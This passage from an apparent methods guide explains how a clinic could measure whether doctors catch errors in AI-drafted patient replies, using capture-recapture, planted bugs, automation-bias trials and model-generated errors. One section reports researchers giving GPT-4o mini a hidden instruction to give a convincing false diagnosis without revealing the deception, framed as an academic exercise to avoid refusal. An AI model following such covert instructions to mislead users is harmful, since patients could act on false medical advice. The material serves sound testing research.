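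For the two doctors, this comes to 59.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50 to 70. The doctors could have missed between zero and about 20 errors.

The method also depends on several conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied it to side effects of medicines, lists some of them: all the cases must be real, both sources must define a case in the same way, and the sources must be independent. The clinic would therefore have to remove false alarms before counting, because a false alarm on only one list makes the estimate too high. The doctors also must not discuss the drafts, because if they point out errors to each other, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

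The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, which is the condition most likely to fail. For example, a batch might contain 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two doctors might have an 80% chance of finding any easy error and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each doctor will find 45 errors, and about 32.5 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 errors in total, which implies that about 5 remain unfound, but the real number is about 42. The estimate is too low because both doctors tend to find the same easy errors, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. Errors that no doctor could recognise don't affect any of the three counts in the formula.

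*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) applied several versions of the method to real software requirements documents with known defects, which NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were again usually too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five inspectors, versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%.

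Few clinics could spare four doctors to check the same drafts. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated inspections by two people and found that Chapman's version worked best. It also points out that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose inspectors find 20 of a document's 30 defects, and their organisation wants them to find at least 57%. If the method puts the total at 24, they will think they have found 83% instead of 67%, but the document passes either way. The clinic could treat its estimate as a probable minimum. If even that minimum includes many unfound errors, the log is a poor guide to what its doctors miss.

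The first use of capture-recapture in software relied on planted errors. As Briand and colleagues recount, Mills proposed in 1972 to add artificial defects to a program before testing it. If testers find 16 of 20 artificial defects and 40 real ones, they have presumably found 80% of the real ones too, which puts the total number of real defects at 50. Critics replied that artificial defects were much easier to find than real ones. If so, the testers have found fewer than 80% of the real defects, and there are more than 50.

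### Collecting errors that people miss

Capture-recapture estimates how many errors remain undetected, but it doesn't supply errors to plant. A tester can collect these by running a model many times on tasks with known answers and comparing each output with the correct answer. This identifies failures whether or not a person would have noticed them.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did this with problems from programming competitions. Each problem came with tests that could check a solution automatically. ChatGPT rarely solved the hardest problems, so the researchers sampled many solutions from it, then made pairs of one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. They showed the pairs to contractors from a group whose members typically had about five years of Python experience. The contractors had 20 minutes to say which solution was correct and could not run the code.

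With enough sampling, the researchers could build sets of solutions that people struggled to tell apart, and their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder. Comments from an AI critic made no significant difference. Picking the better of two solutions differs from reviewing one because the contractors knew that exactly one solution in each pair was wrong and could get half the answers right by guessing, while a reviewer with a single output doesn't know whether it contains an error.

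Sampling can also turn up mistakes that a person might not think to invent. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) started with thousands of attempts by three older models at programming tasks from real projects, and filtered them down to 1,997 failures. In one, a model asked to return a list of a program's options also sorted the list, which wasn't part of the task and made the result wrong. The researchers say that a human developer would rarely do this, and that the code looks reasonable at first glance.

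They left out tasks that depended on other parts of a project, since even a programmer might not have had enough information to do them. A clinic should be equally careful with drafts that are wrong only because the model wasn't given part of the patient's record. These are still natural errors, but they are a fair test only if the doctor can see the missing part. Sorting the failures also takes time. Tambon and colleagues spent about 108 person-hours on 333 of them, or roughly 20 minutes each.

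Medical advice has no equivalent of an automatic test suite, so the clinic would have to choose questions whose answers it can check. It could take 100 real messages about pain from patients on warfarin, generate 50 drafts for each, and search the 5,000 drafts for ibuprofen and similar drugs. A doctor would have to read the matches, because some drafts will mention ibuprofen only to warn against it. If 1% of the drafts wrongly recommend such a drug, the clinic will have 50 natural errors. It could mix these with sound drafts, ask a few doctors outside the test to identify the errors, and keep those they miss most often.

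The errors in a set chosen this way are deliberately hard to catch. A doctor who catches 40% of them may catch far more of the errors in ordinary work, so the clinic should report the result separately from any estimate of the everyday catch rate.

### When the model is replaced

A saved error is still wrong after the clinic's vendor updates the model, but the new model may no longer make it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 removed many errors and introduced some new ones. Llama 3.1 was wrong on 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had got right, while Llama 3 had been wrong on 21.8% of the cases that Llama 3.1 got right.

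Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong. Negative flips can happen even when the new model is better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably predicted which answers would flip, so a tester has to run the new model to find out.

A new version of a model will probably still make some of the old version's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are especially likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base model, or if each is individually accurate. It is therefore reasonable to start looking for the new version's errors among those of the old one.

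After a model update, the clinic should run the saved patient messages through the new model several times each, because the same message can produce a sound draft on one run and a dangerous one on the next. If an error recurs, the clinic can keep it and save the new wording. If it doesn't, the clinic can still use it to check whether doctors are reading carefully, but should leave it out of any estimate of how many of the current model's mistakes doctors catch. The clinic should also run messages that the old model answered correctly, because any new errors will appear in the answers to those messages.

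## Having experts write the errors

Sometimes no error in the clinic's logs matches a specification. For example, the clinic may want a draft that tells a warfarin patient with a swollen knee to rest, but nobody has seen its model make that mistake. The clinic can then ask a doctor to write the error. The doctor can usually change a few words of a sound AI draft, which is quicker than writing a new one and keeps the model's style in the rest of the reply.

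### How OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs

The best-documented case dates from 2024, when McAleese and colleagues were training CriticGPT, a language model that pointed out mistakes in code. They needed code whose bugs they already knew, so they paid contractors to plant bugs in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. They called this step "tampering", and it had three parts:

1. The contractor edited the answer to introduce subtle bugs.
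2. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation, worded as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor ran an AI critic on the edited code and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

The explanation served as an answer key. When contractors later rated critiques of the code, they agreed with one another more about whether a critique had found the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The researchers could have used unedited answers instead, but many of those had no serious bug, and contractors might not have noticed what a critique had missed.

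The researchers did not enforce the third step strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably subtler. The rule is lenient because a bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time therefore passes 49% of the time. If the rule required three misses, the same bug would pass less than 1% of the time.

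The critics in this step were ChatGPT and an early CriticGPT, which are weak by today's standards. If the clinic ran the same check with a current model, fewer errors would pass. The clinic should look closely at the ones that did, since a strong model may ignore a supposed error because the advice is acceptable.

The inserted bugs were harder to catch and, on average, more severe than the natural bugs that people had noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers. But this doesn't show that experts write harder errors than models make, because the comparison, like a correction log, left out the natural bugs that nobody had noticed.

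McAleese and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is that inserted bugs are quite different from natural errors, even though small classifiers trained to recognise tampered code struggled to do so. For example, one version of their model, CriticGPT, was trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned not to report many types of error that were rare among them. Doctors who practise mostly on planted errors might develop the same blind spots.

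### Editing a model's first draft

An expert can also start from an error that a model has drafted. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of sound and flawed solutions to difficult problems, and obtained the flawed ones in different ways:

| Dataset | Subject | Source of the flawed solutions | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 corrupted solutions that experts had written | The researchers revised or discarded the results |
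| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | GPT-4 made the mistakes on its own | Clinicians explained what was wrong |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Experts marked the flawed sentences |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions | Experts made most of them subtler |
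| Python650 | Competition programming | GPT-4 added a bug to correct code written by people | Programmers judged each solution after automatic tests had confirmed the bug |

Experts did the most writing for GPQA Diamond Plus. Of the 20 experts, 17 had a PhD in a relevant field. The experts modified 165 of GPT-4's 198 flawed drafts (five in six) and accepted the other 33 unchanged. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer model's drafts might need fewer changes.

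The instructions required these experts to write a flawed solution that led to a wrong answer and could convince a non-expert, even one with time to look up formulas and check calculations. The solution also had to contain a clear first error, ideally one that other experts would place at the same step. This makes scoring easier, because a reviewer who objects to a different step has probably not found the planted error.

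In 19 cases the researchers changed the answer options, most often because an expert could not write a good deceptive argument for any of the wrong ones. The researchers began with 187 detailed TheoremQA solutions to corrupt and kept 95. They discarded the others because the original was faulty or too brief to verify, or because GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. In four of the 95, the corrupted working still reached the right answer.

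### Flawed diagnostic advice in a medical trial

The closest medical equivalent is a randomised trial in Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians had access to unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

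Physicians given the unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). These scores appear to be averages over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points.

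Reading the errors may have had an even larger effect, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who never opened the flawed advice could not accept or reject it. The clinic should likewise record whether the doctor opened each draft and exclude unopened drafts from the catch rate.

It is unclear how hard the errors were to spot. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, says they were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and identifiable by trained doctors. An earlier registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the flawed information as "generated by the LLM", which suggests that the team had ChatGPT produce it. Neither registration names anyone who wrote, edited or checked the errors. Three of the five principal investigators listed on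 the trial database Syfrah (2025) have medical degrees, so the team could have vetted the errors. But the description "deliberate errors" fits both near misses and absurd diagnoses, and accepting a near miss would imply something very different about a doctor than accepting an absurd diagnosis.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up from the same university, had 72 physicians with AI training diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on how confident three language models were in the advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

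According to the follow-up's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the team adapted the cases from real ones and prepared the recommendations in advance so that everyone read identical text. The team introduced "clinical reasoning flaws" into three of the recommendations, but again the registration doesn't identify who wrote or checked these flaws.

### Would any wrong advice have done the same?

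Zwaan, Rodman, Shimizu and colleagues objected that the first trial measured the effect of wrong information in general. On this view, a colleague's mistaken referral letter might mislead a doctor just as badly, so the result is weak evidence of deference to AI in particular. The objection to the design is sound, because both groups had advice from ChatGPT and nobody had the same wrong advice from another source. The follow-up doesn't resolve the objection either, because a warning light might also have helped doctors who were reading a colleague's letter.

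Another problem is that nobody in the trial worked without AI. The comparison group had good advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help, a gain of about 12 percentage points. If good advice helped the doctors in Pakistan as much, losing it would account for about half of the estimated 23-point gap. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different cases and scoring.

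To settle the question, a trial would randomly assign doctors to one of four conditions, using the same cases in each:

| Condition | Correct diagnoses (made-up figures) |
|---|---|
| No advice | 75% |
| Correct advice, labelled as the AI's | 85% |
| Wrong advice, labelled as the AI's | 55% |
| The same wrong advice, labelled as a colleague's | 60% |

With these results, wrong AI advice would do 20 points of harm compared with no advice, but only 5 of those points would be due to the AI label. A trial would need about 1,500 independent judgements in each of the last two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. In the first Pakistani trial, 22 doctors each judged three flawed cases, giving 66 judgements.

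A simpler design asks each doctor for a diagnosis before showing the advice. The tester then counts how often doctors abandon a correct first diagnosis for the wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, recommends this measure because it separates automation bias from other errors of judgement. The design would still need the condition with a colleague's advice to answer Zwaan and colleagues. It also makes doctors commit to a diagnosis first, which they don't do when they open an AI draft in an inbox.

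If the clinic only wants to know how many wrong drafts get through, it can ignore the objection, because a patient who takes ibuprofen with warfarin is in danger whatever made the doctor approve the draft. But the doctor's reason matters when the clinic decides how to prevent such mistakes. Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of language models is unlikely to help much if they would have trusted the same sentence from a colleague.

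### Errors planted in scientific papers

Editors were testing expert reviewers with planted errors long before language models could write drafts. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues altered three published papers on randomised trials so that each contained nine major and five minor errors. They sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to test whether training improved the reviews.

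A later analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, covers 607 reviewers. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. Trained reviewers found about one more major error than untrained ones on the second paper, but training had no clear benefit on the third paper some months later.

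Two researchers independently counted the major errors that each review mentioned, and their counts agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two editors who rated the overall quality of the same reviews agreed less (0.65). As with the inserted bugs, people find it easier to agree on whether a reviewer caught a specified error than on whether the review was good.

But the figure of about 30% probably understates what the reviewers could see. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, the health researcher Trisha Greenhalgh described reviewing a paper for an earlier *BMJ* test without knowing it was a test. Greenhalgh listed three fatal flaws, wrote that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered more detailed comments, which the editors never requested. A count of errors would have shown three catches and several misses, although Greenhalgh had already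 made the right decision. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped listing errors once they had decided against the paper. The clinic can avoid this problem by planting one error per draft.

The reviewers also knew the papers were part of a study. Some searched the literature, found the original articles and realised someone had corrupted the text, so they looked harder for errors. Others who found the originals assumed the papers were good. If the clinic edits an old draft, it should make sure the doctor can't find the original in the patient's record.

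Telling people what to expect may change how they check, though the evidence is mixed. Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians partway through that GPT-4 did poorly on the medical questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, but the pooled agreement of the other clinicians did not change.

### Choosing and briefing the writers

The writer needs to know the subject about as well as the reviewer does. A doctor knows that a swollen knee after a fall is more worrying in someone on warfarin, while a layperson would probably invent a cruder error. The clinic could use doctors from another practice, plus a pharmacist for the drug errors. None of them should be reviewers in the test.

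The writers shouldn't score the results either. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated their own critiques more highly than independent raters did. Similarly, a writer who is proud of a subtle error may be too ready to decide that a doctor missed it.

The brief should start from the error specification and describe the intended reader. The instructions in *FindTheFlaws* asked for solutions that would fool a non-expert, but the clinic's reader is a doctor. A suitable target is an error that a competent doctor would catch by reading the draft and looking at the medication list, but could miss by skimming. The writer should then work as follows:

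- Start from a real AI draft and change as little as possible.
- Follow the change through the rest of the reply.
- Write one or two sentences explaining the error, as a doctor would when correcting a colleague's draft.
- Return the specification if no plausible error fits it.

The writer has to make the rest of the draft consistent with the error. Suppose the original draft recommends one gram of paracetamol up to four times a day and warns against ibuprofen. If the writer only replaces "paracetamol" with "ibuprofen", the draft recommends far too much ibuprofen and then warns against it, so the doctor could catch the error without thinking about warfarin. The writer also has to change the dose and remove the warning.

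Citations need similar care if the clinic's system provides them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they judged that none of its cited sources supported it, but only 35% of the time when they judged that at least one did. Some of this difference may be because people who already believe an answer are more likely to think a source supports it. Even so, a convincing reference may make an error much harder to catch, so writers should add one only if the model's natural errors come with such references.

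### Time and money

None of these studies reports how long it takes to write an error. The nearest figures are for finding errors. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review a piece of code and write a critique, and the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* reported a median of 29 minutes per medical question. Editing one sentence of a short reply should be quicker, but the writer also has to choose a suitable draft, make the rest of the reply consistent with the change, and write the explanation.

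To take made-up figures, suppose the clinic wants 40 planted errors and expects to discard half of its writers' drafts, about the same share as was dropped from the TheoremQA solutions. It would need 80 drafts. If each takes 30 minutes to write and 15 minutes for a second doctor to check, the total is 60 hours. At £100 an hour, the set would cost £6,000, or £150 per usable error. The clinic could save money by using suitable natural errors from its logs and paying experts only to fill the gaps.

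A second check on every draft would be more thorough than OpenAI's quality control, in which a more experienced contractor reviewed a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. Those contractors were doing large-scale rating work, whereas with only 40 errors, a single faulty one would noticeably affect a doctor's score.

### When one writer's habits become a pattern

Nick Black, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, created all three of the *BMJ* test papers. Biased randomisation was the error that reviewers found most often in each of them. A reviewer who noticed it in the first paper had reason to look for it in the next two. The clinic's writers could create the same problem less visibly. If a doctor favours drug interaction errors and always puts them in the second paragraph, reviewers will learn to look for them there.

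Using one writer also makes the catch rate less informative, because errors by the same person tend to be similarly hard. A formula from survey sampling shows how much. If there are n errors in total and each writer contributes m of them, they are worth about as much as this many errors from n different writers:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike one writer's errors are in difficulty. It is 0 if they are no more alike than errors by different people and 1 if they are all equally hard. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, 40 errors by a single writer give about as much information as 8 errors by different people. Four writers with ten errors each raise this to 21, and eight writers with five each to 29. Each new writer needs time to learn the brief, so four is a reasonable compromise for a clinic.

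The clinic should assign specifications to writers at random. If the pharmacist writes every drug error and a doctor writes every omission, the clinic won't know whether reviewers find omissions in general difficult or only that doctor's. It should also record the writer's name in each specification and compare catch rates by writer over time. If reviewers get better at catching one writer's errors but not the others', they have probably learned that writer's habits, and the clinic should replace that writer.

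## Generating errors with language models

A language model can write an error in seconds, which could save the clinic most of the cost of expert writers. The clinic can ask a model for a wrong answer, have it insert an error into a correct draft, or train it on real errors to produce similar ones. It can also lead a model to make its own mistakes and keep the wrong drafts.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of benchmarks for detecting AI errors, distinguishes "synthetic" errors, which someone creates directly, from "semi-natural" errors, which a model makes by itself under deliberately arranged conditions. Synthetic errors are easier to control, but they may reflect how someone made them more than how models usually fail. Semi-natural errors, though real, over-represent whatever failure the arranged conditions cause.

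### Asking for a wrong answer

The simplest method is to give a language model a question and instruct it to write a complete wrong answer. Hunter and colleagues used a question about a 35-year-old woman with increasing shortness of breath and "wide splitting" of the second heart sound, which means that the two valves that produce the sound close unusually far apart in time. The correct choice among five conditions is atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, and GPT-4o mini usually chose it.

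Hunter and colleagues then added a hidden instruction telling the model to give a false answer with a very short explanation, as convincing as possible, and not to reveal that it was misleading the user. The model now chose aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and explained that this makes the heart work harder and so changes the timing of the heart sounds.

The explanation is convincing because it is partly true. Aortic stenosis does change the timing, but it delays the closing of the aortic valve, which normally closes first, so it tends to narrow the gap or reverse the order. But the instruction let the model choose which wrong answer to use, and another choice could have spoiled the test. Pulmonary embolism was also on the list, and a large embolism can widen the split too, so a doctor could reasonably have defended accepting that answer.

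A model may also refuse the request. Hunter and colleagues told the model that the task was part of a helpful academic exercise, presumably to make a refusal less likely. A refusal is easy to see. It is worse if the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly, because the clinic may then count a doctor's correct approval as a missed error. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, warn that models prompted to hallucinate may answer correctly instead. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, similarly note that models simulating students usually write correct or nearly correct code when given a general prompt.

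Models can also give the error away. The bug-writing prompt in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has to forbid comments such as "introduce bug here". In a reply to a patient, the equivalent might be a remark that some doctors would advise against the treatment. Asking for the most convincing answer possible can instead make the tone overconfident. If the clinic's system normally writes "you can try" and the planted drafts say "you should definitely take", doctors can learn to distrust the word "definitely" without checking the medicine.

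### Editing a correct draft

A tester who needs a particular error can give a model a correct output and an error specification, and get back the same output with the error inserted. The most thorough recent example is an audit of AI systems that review scientific papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made four versions of each. One was an unaltered copy, for measuring false alarms. The other three each contained four errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant, and the researchers arranged them so that every type appeared once at every severity. For one paper, the arrangement could look like this:

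| | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Subtle | Clear | Blatant | Subtle |
| Copy 2 | Clear | Blatant | Subtle | Clear |
| Copy 3 | Blatant | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |

The process produced 357 errors instead of 360 because one paper had too few equations for three mathematical errors. Spreading the errors over three copies kept each copy closer to a normal paper. It also let the researchers compare error types and severities without differences between papers affecting the comparison.

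To make each error, they gave a language model the full source text of the paper, a description of one of 33 kinds of mistake, and rules about where that kind could go. The model proposed a single edit, and a program called a validator accepted or rejected it. The validator required that:

- the passage to replace occurred exactly once in the source;
- the replacement actually changed the text;
- the edit did not add, remove or alter any reference to another paper;
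- the edited source still compiled into a document.

If an edit failed the checks, the researchers tried another of the same type. These checks are easy to run and catch many technical faults, but they don't show whether the new text is wrong. One "subtle" edit only removed "Schechter-like" from a description of a mathematical model, which made the sentence less informative but still true.

Many of the other edits were wrong mainly because they contradicted text the model hadn't changed. In one abstract, the model changed "14 dwarf spheroidal galaxies" to 140, but the body of the paper still gave 14 and a table listed them all. A careful reader could catch this without knowing any astrophysics. A draft that recommends ibuprofen and then warns against it has the same fault.

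The reviewers in the audit were AI systems, so the results don't show how well people would do. When the researchers asked for a referee report in one sentence, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Reviewers also have to look at the evidence. The researchers' own system, which always downloaded the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. No other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming assistant, could have retrieved the papers but never did. A doctor who has to open another window to see the medication list might not open it either, so the clinic should record whether they do.

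The unaltered copies could contain errors of their own, so Zubeldia and colleagues had to judge every complaint that the systems made about them. For most systems, less than 10% of these complaints were clearly false. This percentage is not a false-alarm rate, because it counts complaints rather than papers. The researchers' own system made 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and about three (2.8%) were clearly false, but these could have affected as many as three of the 15 papers.

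Each altered copy contained four errors, and noticing one might have made a reviewer more or less likely to notice another. The researchers found no sign that the severity of the other errors in a copy affected whether reviewers noticed a given error. They could not tell whether the presence of other errors had an effect, because they had no copies with a single error. This is another reason for the clinic to plant only one error per draft.

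Short programs are easier to edit than papers. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and a smaller open-weight one, add bugs to 3,043 faulty programs and 1,361 corrected ones. They told each model to add exactly one new bug of a listed type, leave existing bugs alone, avoid comments and formatting changes, and report the new bug's type and exact position. Each model received one request for each of the 4,404 programs, which produced 8,808 altered programs.

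The rules against comments and formatting changes remove two easy ways to spot the bug, and the reported position lets the tester check whether a reviewer found it. But Granger and colleagues checked only whether the altered programs had valid syntax and compiled, so some of the bugs may not affect the output. Running the test cases they had for every program could have shown which bugs did. They also say naturally occurring AI faults would be more realistic, but collecting enough of them was not feasible.

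Some later prompts include this kind of check. *WitnessGym* (2026) requires the model to make a real change to the code that causes a specified test to fail because of the bug. If the test still passes, the model must revise its edit, and it can run the test at most three times in total. The prompt also tells the model not to report success if it has changed nothing.

A tester should expect to discard some of the edits. *FormalRx* (2026), a project on translating mathematics into a language that computers can check, used a model to produce about 70,000 faulty translations. Around 56,000 of them compiled, and 52,521, or 75% of the total, passed a second model's check. The clinic has no compiler for medical advice, so its yield could be lower.

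### Training a model on real errors

You can also train a model on a large set of correct outputs paired with real, labelled mistakes, so that it learns to add similar mistakes to new material.

*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TableEG, a language model that generates errors in data tables, such as lists of flights or films. An older program, BART, creates errors by rule, and might turn "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX" or "142 min" into "142 mix". People rarely make such mistakes. TableEG instead replaced "Forrest Gump" with the title of another real film, "The Truman Show", and "142 min" with "521 min".

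TableEG is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model, fine-tuned on 12 collections of real data with labelled errors. Each training example contained an instruction, part of a table and the expected output. In the main task, the model received clean rows and had to return the location of a cell, the type of error and the wrong value. It was also trained to find and correct errors, and to do general tasks such as swapping columns, because language models otherwise handle the structure of tables poorly. Users of the trained model can set the number of errors and the mix of types.

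TableEG averaged 77.8% over four tables on the researchers' measure of similarity to real errors, compared with 49.4% for BART and 50.5% for GPT-3.5 without additional training. TableEG was trained on two of the four tables, and its lead was smaller on the other two. The measure also used TableEG's internal representation of the text, which may have favoured TableEG. GPT-3.5 is also a weak model by current standards.

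The researchers also ran existing error-detection programs on the generated errors and the real ones. If the two were equally hard to find, a program would catch the same share of each. The best program, Raha, had these catch rates:

| Table | Generated errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 85% | 94% |
| Films | 89% | 96% |
| Companies | 94% | 73% |
| Marketing survey | 49% | 31% |

Liu and colleagues describe the results on generated and real errors as closely aligned across nearly all the tables and programs. That is fair for the flights and films tables, but in the other two, Raha caught about 20 percentage points more of the generated errors than of the real ones. A clinic that tested its doctors with a generator like this could overestimate the share of real errors they catch by as much.

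The clinic probably has too few recorded errors to train a model. The flights table alone contains about 4,000 wrong cells, while the clinic's imaginary log has 200 errors, all of which somebody caught. A model trained on that log would learn to make errors that doctors already notice, and might also memorise details about patients. It would be easier to describe the common errors in the prompt. Keramati and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-4 produced a plausible mix of student bugs only when the researchers told it what the common errors were and how often each occurred.

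### Collecting a handicapped model's own mistakes

In the last method, the tester gives a model a task it is likely to get wrong, collects many attempts and keeps the wrong ones, without ever asking the model to make an error. To make errors more likely, the tester can use a weaker model, withhold information or make the task harder.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) produced errors by having models answer questions without the source text. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers based on Wikipedia passages, and other models answered the questions without seeing the passages. Some responses were correct, but others were made up. A strong model compared each response with the passage and the reference answer, and marked the words that were wrong.

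Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for hard questions instead. They gave questions and source documents to a large commercial model and kept the cases where its answer shared very few words with the reference answer. Two smaller models then answered the same questions, and people labelled all the answers sentence by sentence. Only 35% of the final collection contained a hallucination, since a correct answer can use different words from the reference. The filter reduced the reading, but people still had to decide which answers were wrong.

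The clinic could have its own drafting system answer the warfarin patient's message without the medication list, which the doctor would still see. When the system recommends ibuprofen, it does so because nothing in its input warns against it. The dose will be right for ibuprofen, and no leftover warning will contradict the advice. The draft will also sound like the clinic's other drafts, which a weaker model's draft might not.

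But many of these drafts may not be wrong. A good model that doesn't know what a patient takes will often add that people on blood thinners should avoid ibuprofen, which is correct. The clinic also can't choose which mistake it gets, and many of the errors will come from missing information and few from bad reasoning. If the clinic's system usually has the medication list, it may seldom make this mistake in normal use, so these errors don't belong in an estimate of the everyday catch rate.

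### Instructed and sincere errors compared

Several recent studies test whether errors made on request resemble those that models make while trying to answer correctly. In HaluEval, a well-known dataset, a model wrote the false answers on instruction. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate false answers from true ones, and it had an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval. (F1 combines the share of false answers found with the share of flagged answers that are actually false.) It scored only 66% to 69% on two datasets of errors that models made while trying to answer correctly. *PARALLAX* (2026) used a simple measure of shared words, with no access to the model that wrote the answers. Given a random false answer and a random true one from HaluEval, this measure ranked them correctly 98% of the time.

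Instructed errors may not always be this easy to recognise. HaluEval dates from 2023, its source texts are much shorter than those in the other two collections, and it gives a classifier many more examples to learn from. The researchers also say that such errors can look natural to a person, so a doctor might not notice the pattern that a classifier finds, although a doctor who reviews planted drafts for months also gets some practice at spotting errors.

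Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, made a closer comparison, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote both kinds of error. In one condition, they told it to introduce a subtle bug into an existing software project. In the other, they asked it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the cases where it broke something by accident. Three models then tried to fix the bugs:

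| | Instructed bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Fixed by GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Fixed by GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Average number of files changed | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average size of the change (tokens, or word fragments) | 435 | 4,376 |

The two stronger models found the accidental bugs harder than the instructed ones, perhaps largely because the changes that introduced them were ten times as big. The accidental bugs were also more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that of bugs in real projects. But the instructed bugs were closer in size to the real ones, which averaged about 390 tokens.

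The prompt may be part of the reason the instructed bugs lacked variety. It suggested several kinds of bug, mostly involving data that different parts of a program share or change unexpectedly, and most of the resulting bugs were of those kinds. If the clinic's prompt gives a drug interaction as its example, many of the resulting errors will probably be drug interactions.

Other results are more favourable to synthetic errors. Keramati and colleagues mixed 196 faulty Java programs written by Claude Sonnet 4 with 205 written by students. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which were which, took about 84% of the model's programs for students' work, though the model's errors covered a narrower range. Because the model was imitating students' mistakes, this result doesn't show whether a model can imitate its own. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on false statements that a model had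 inserted into reviews of scientific papers, then tested it on 1,161 authentic reviews. The detector found all 20 genuine errors, so the inserted errors must have resembled them in some way. But it had a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector flagged about 250 sound ones.

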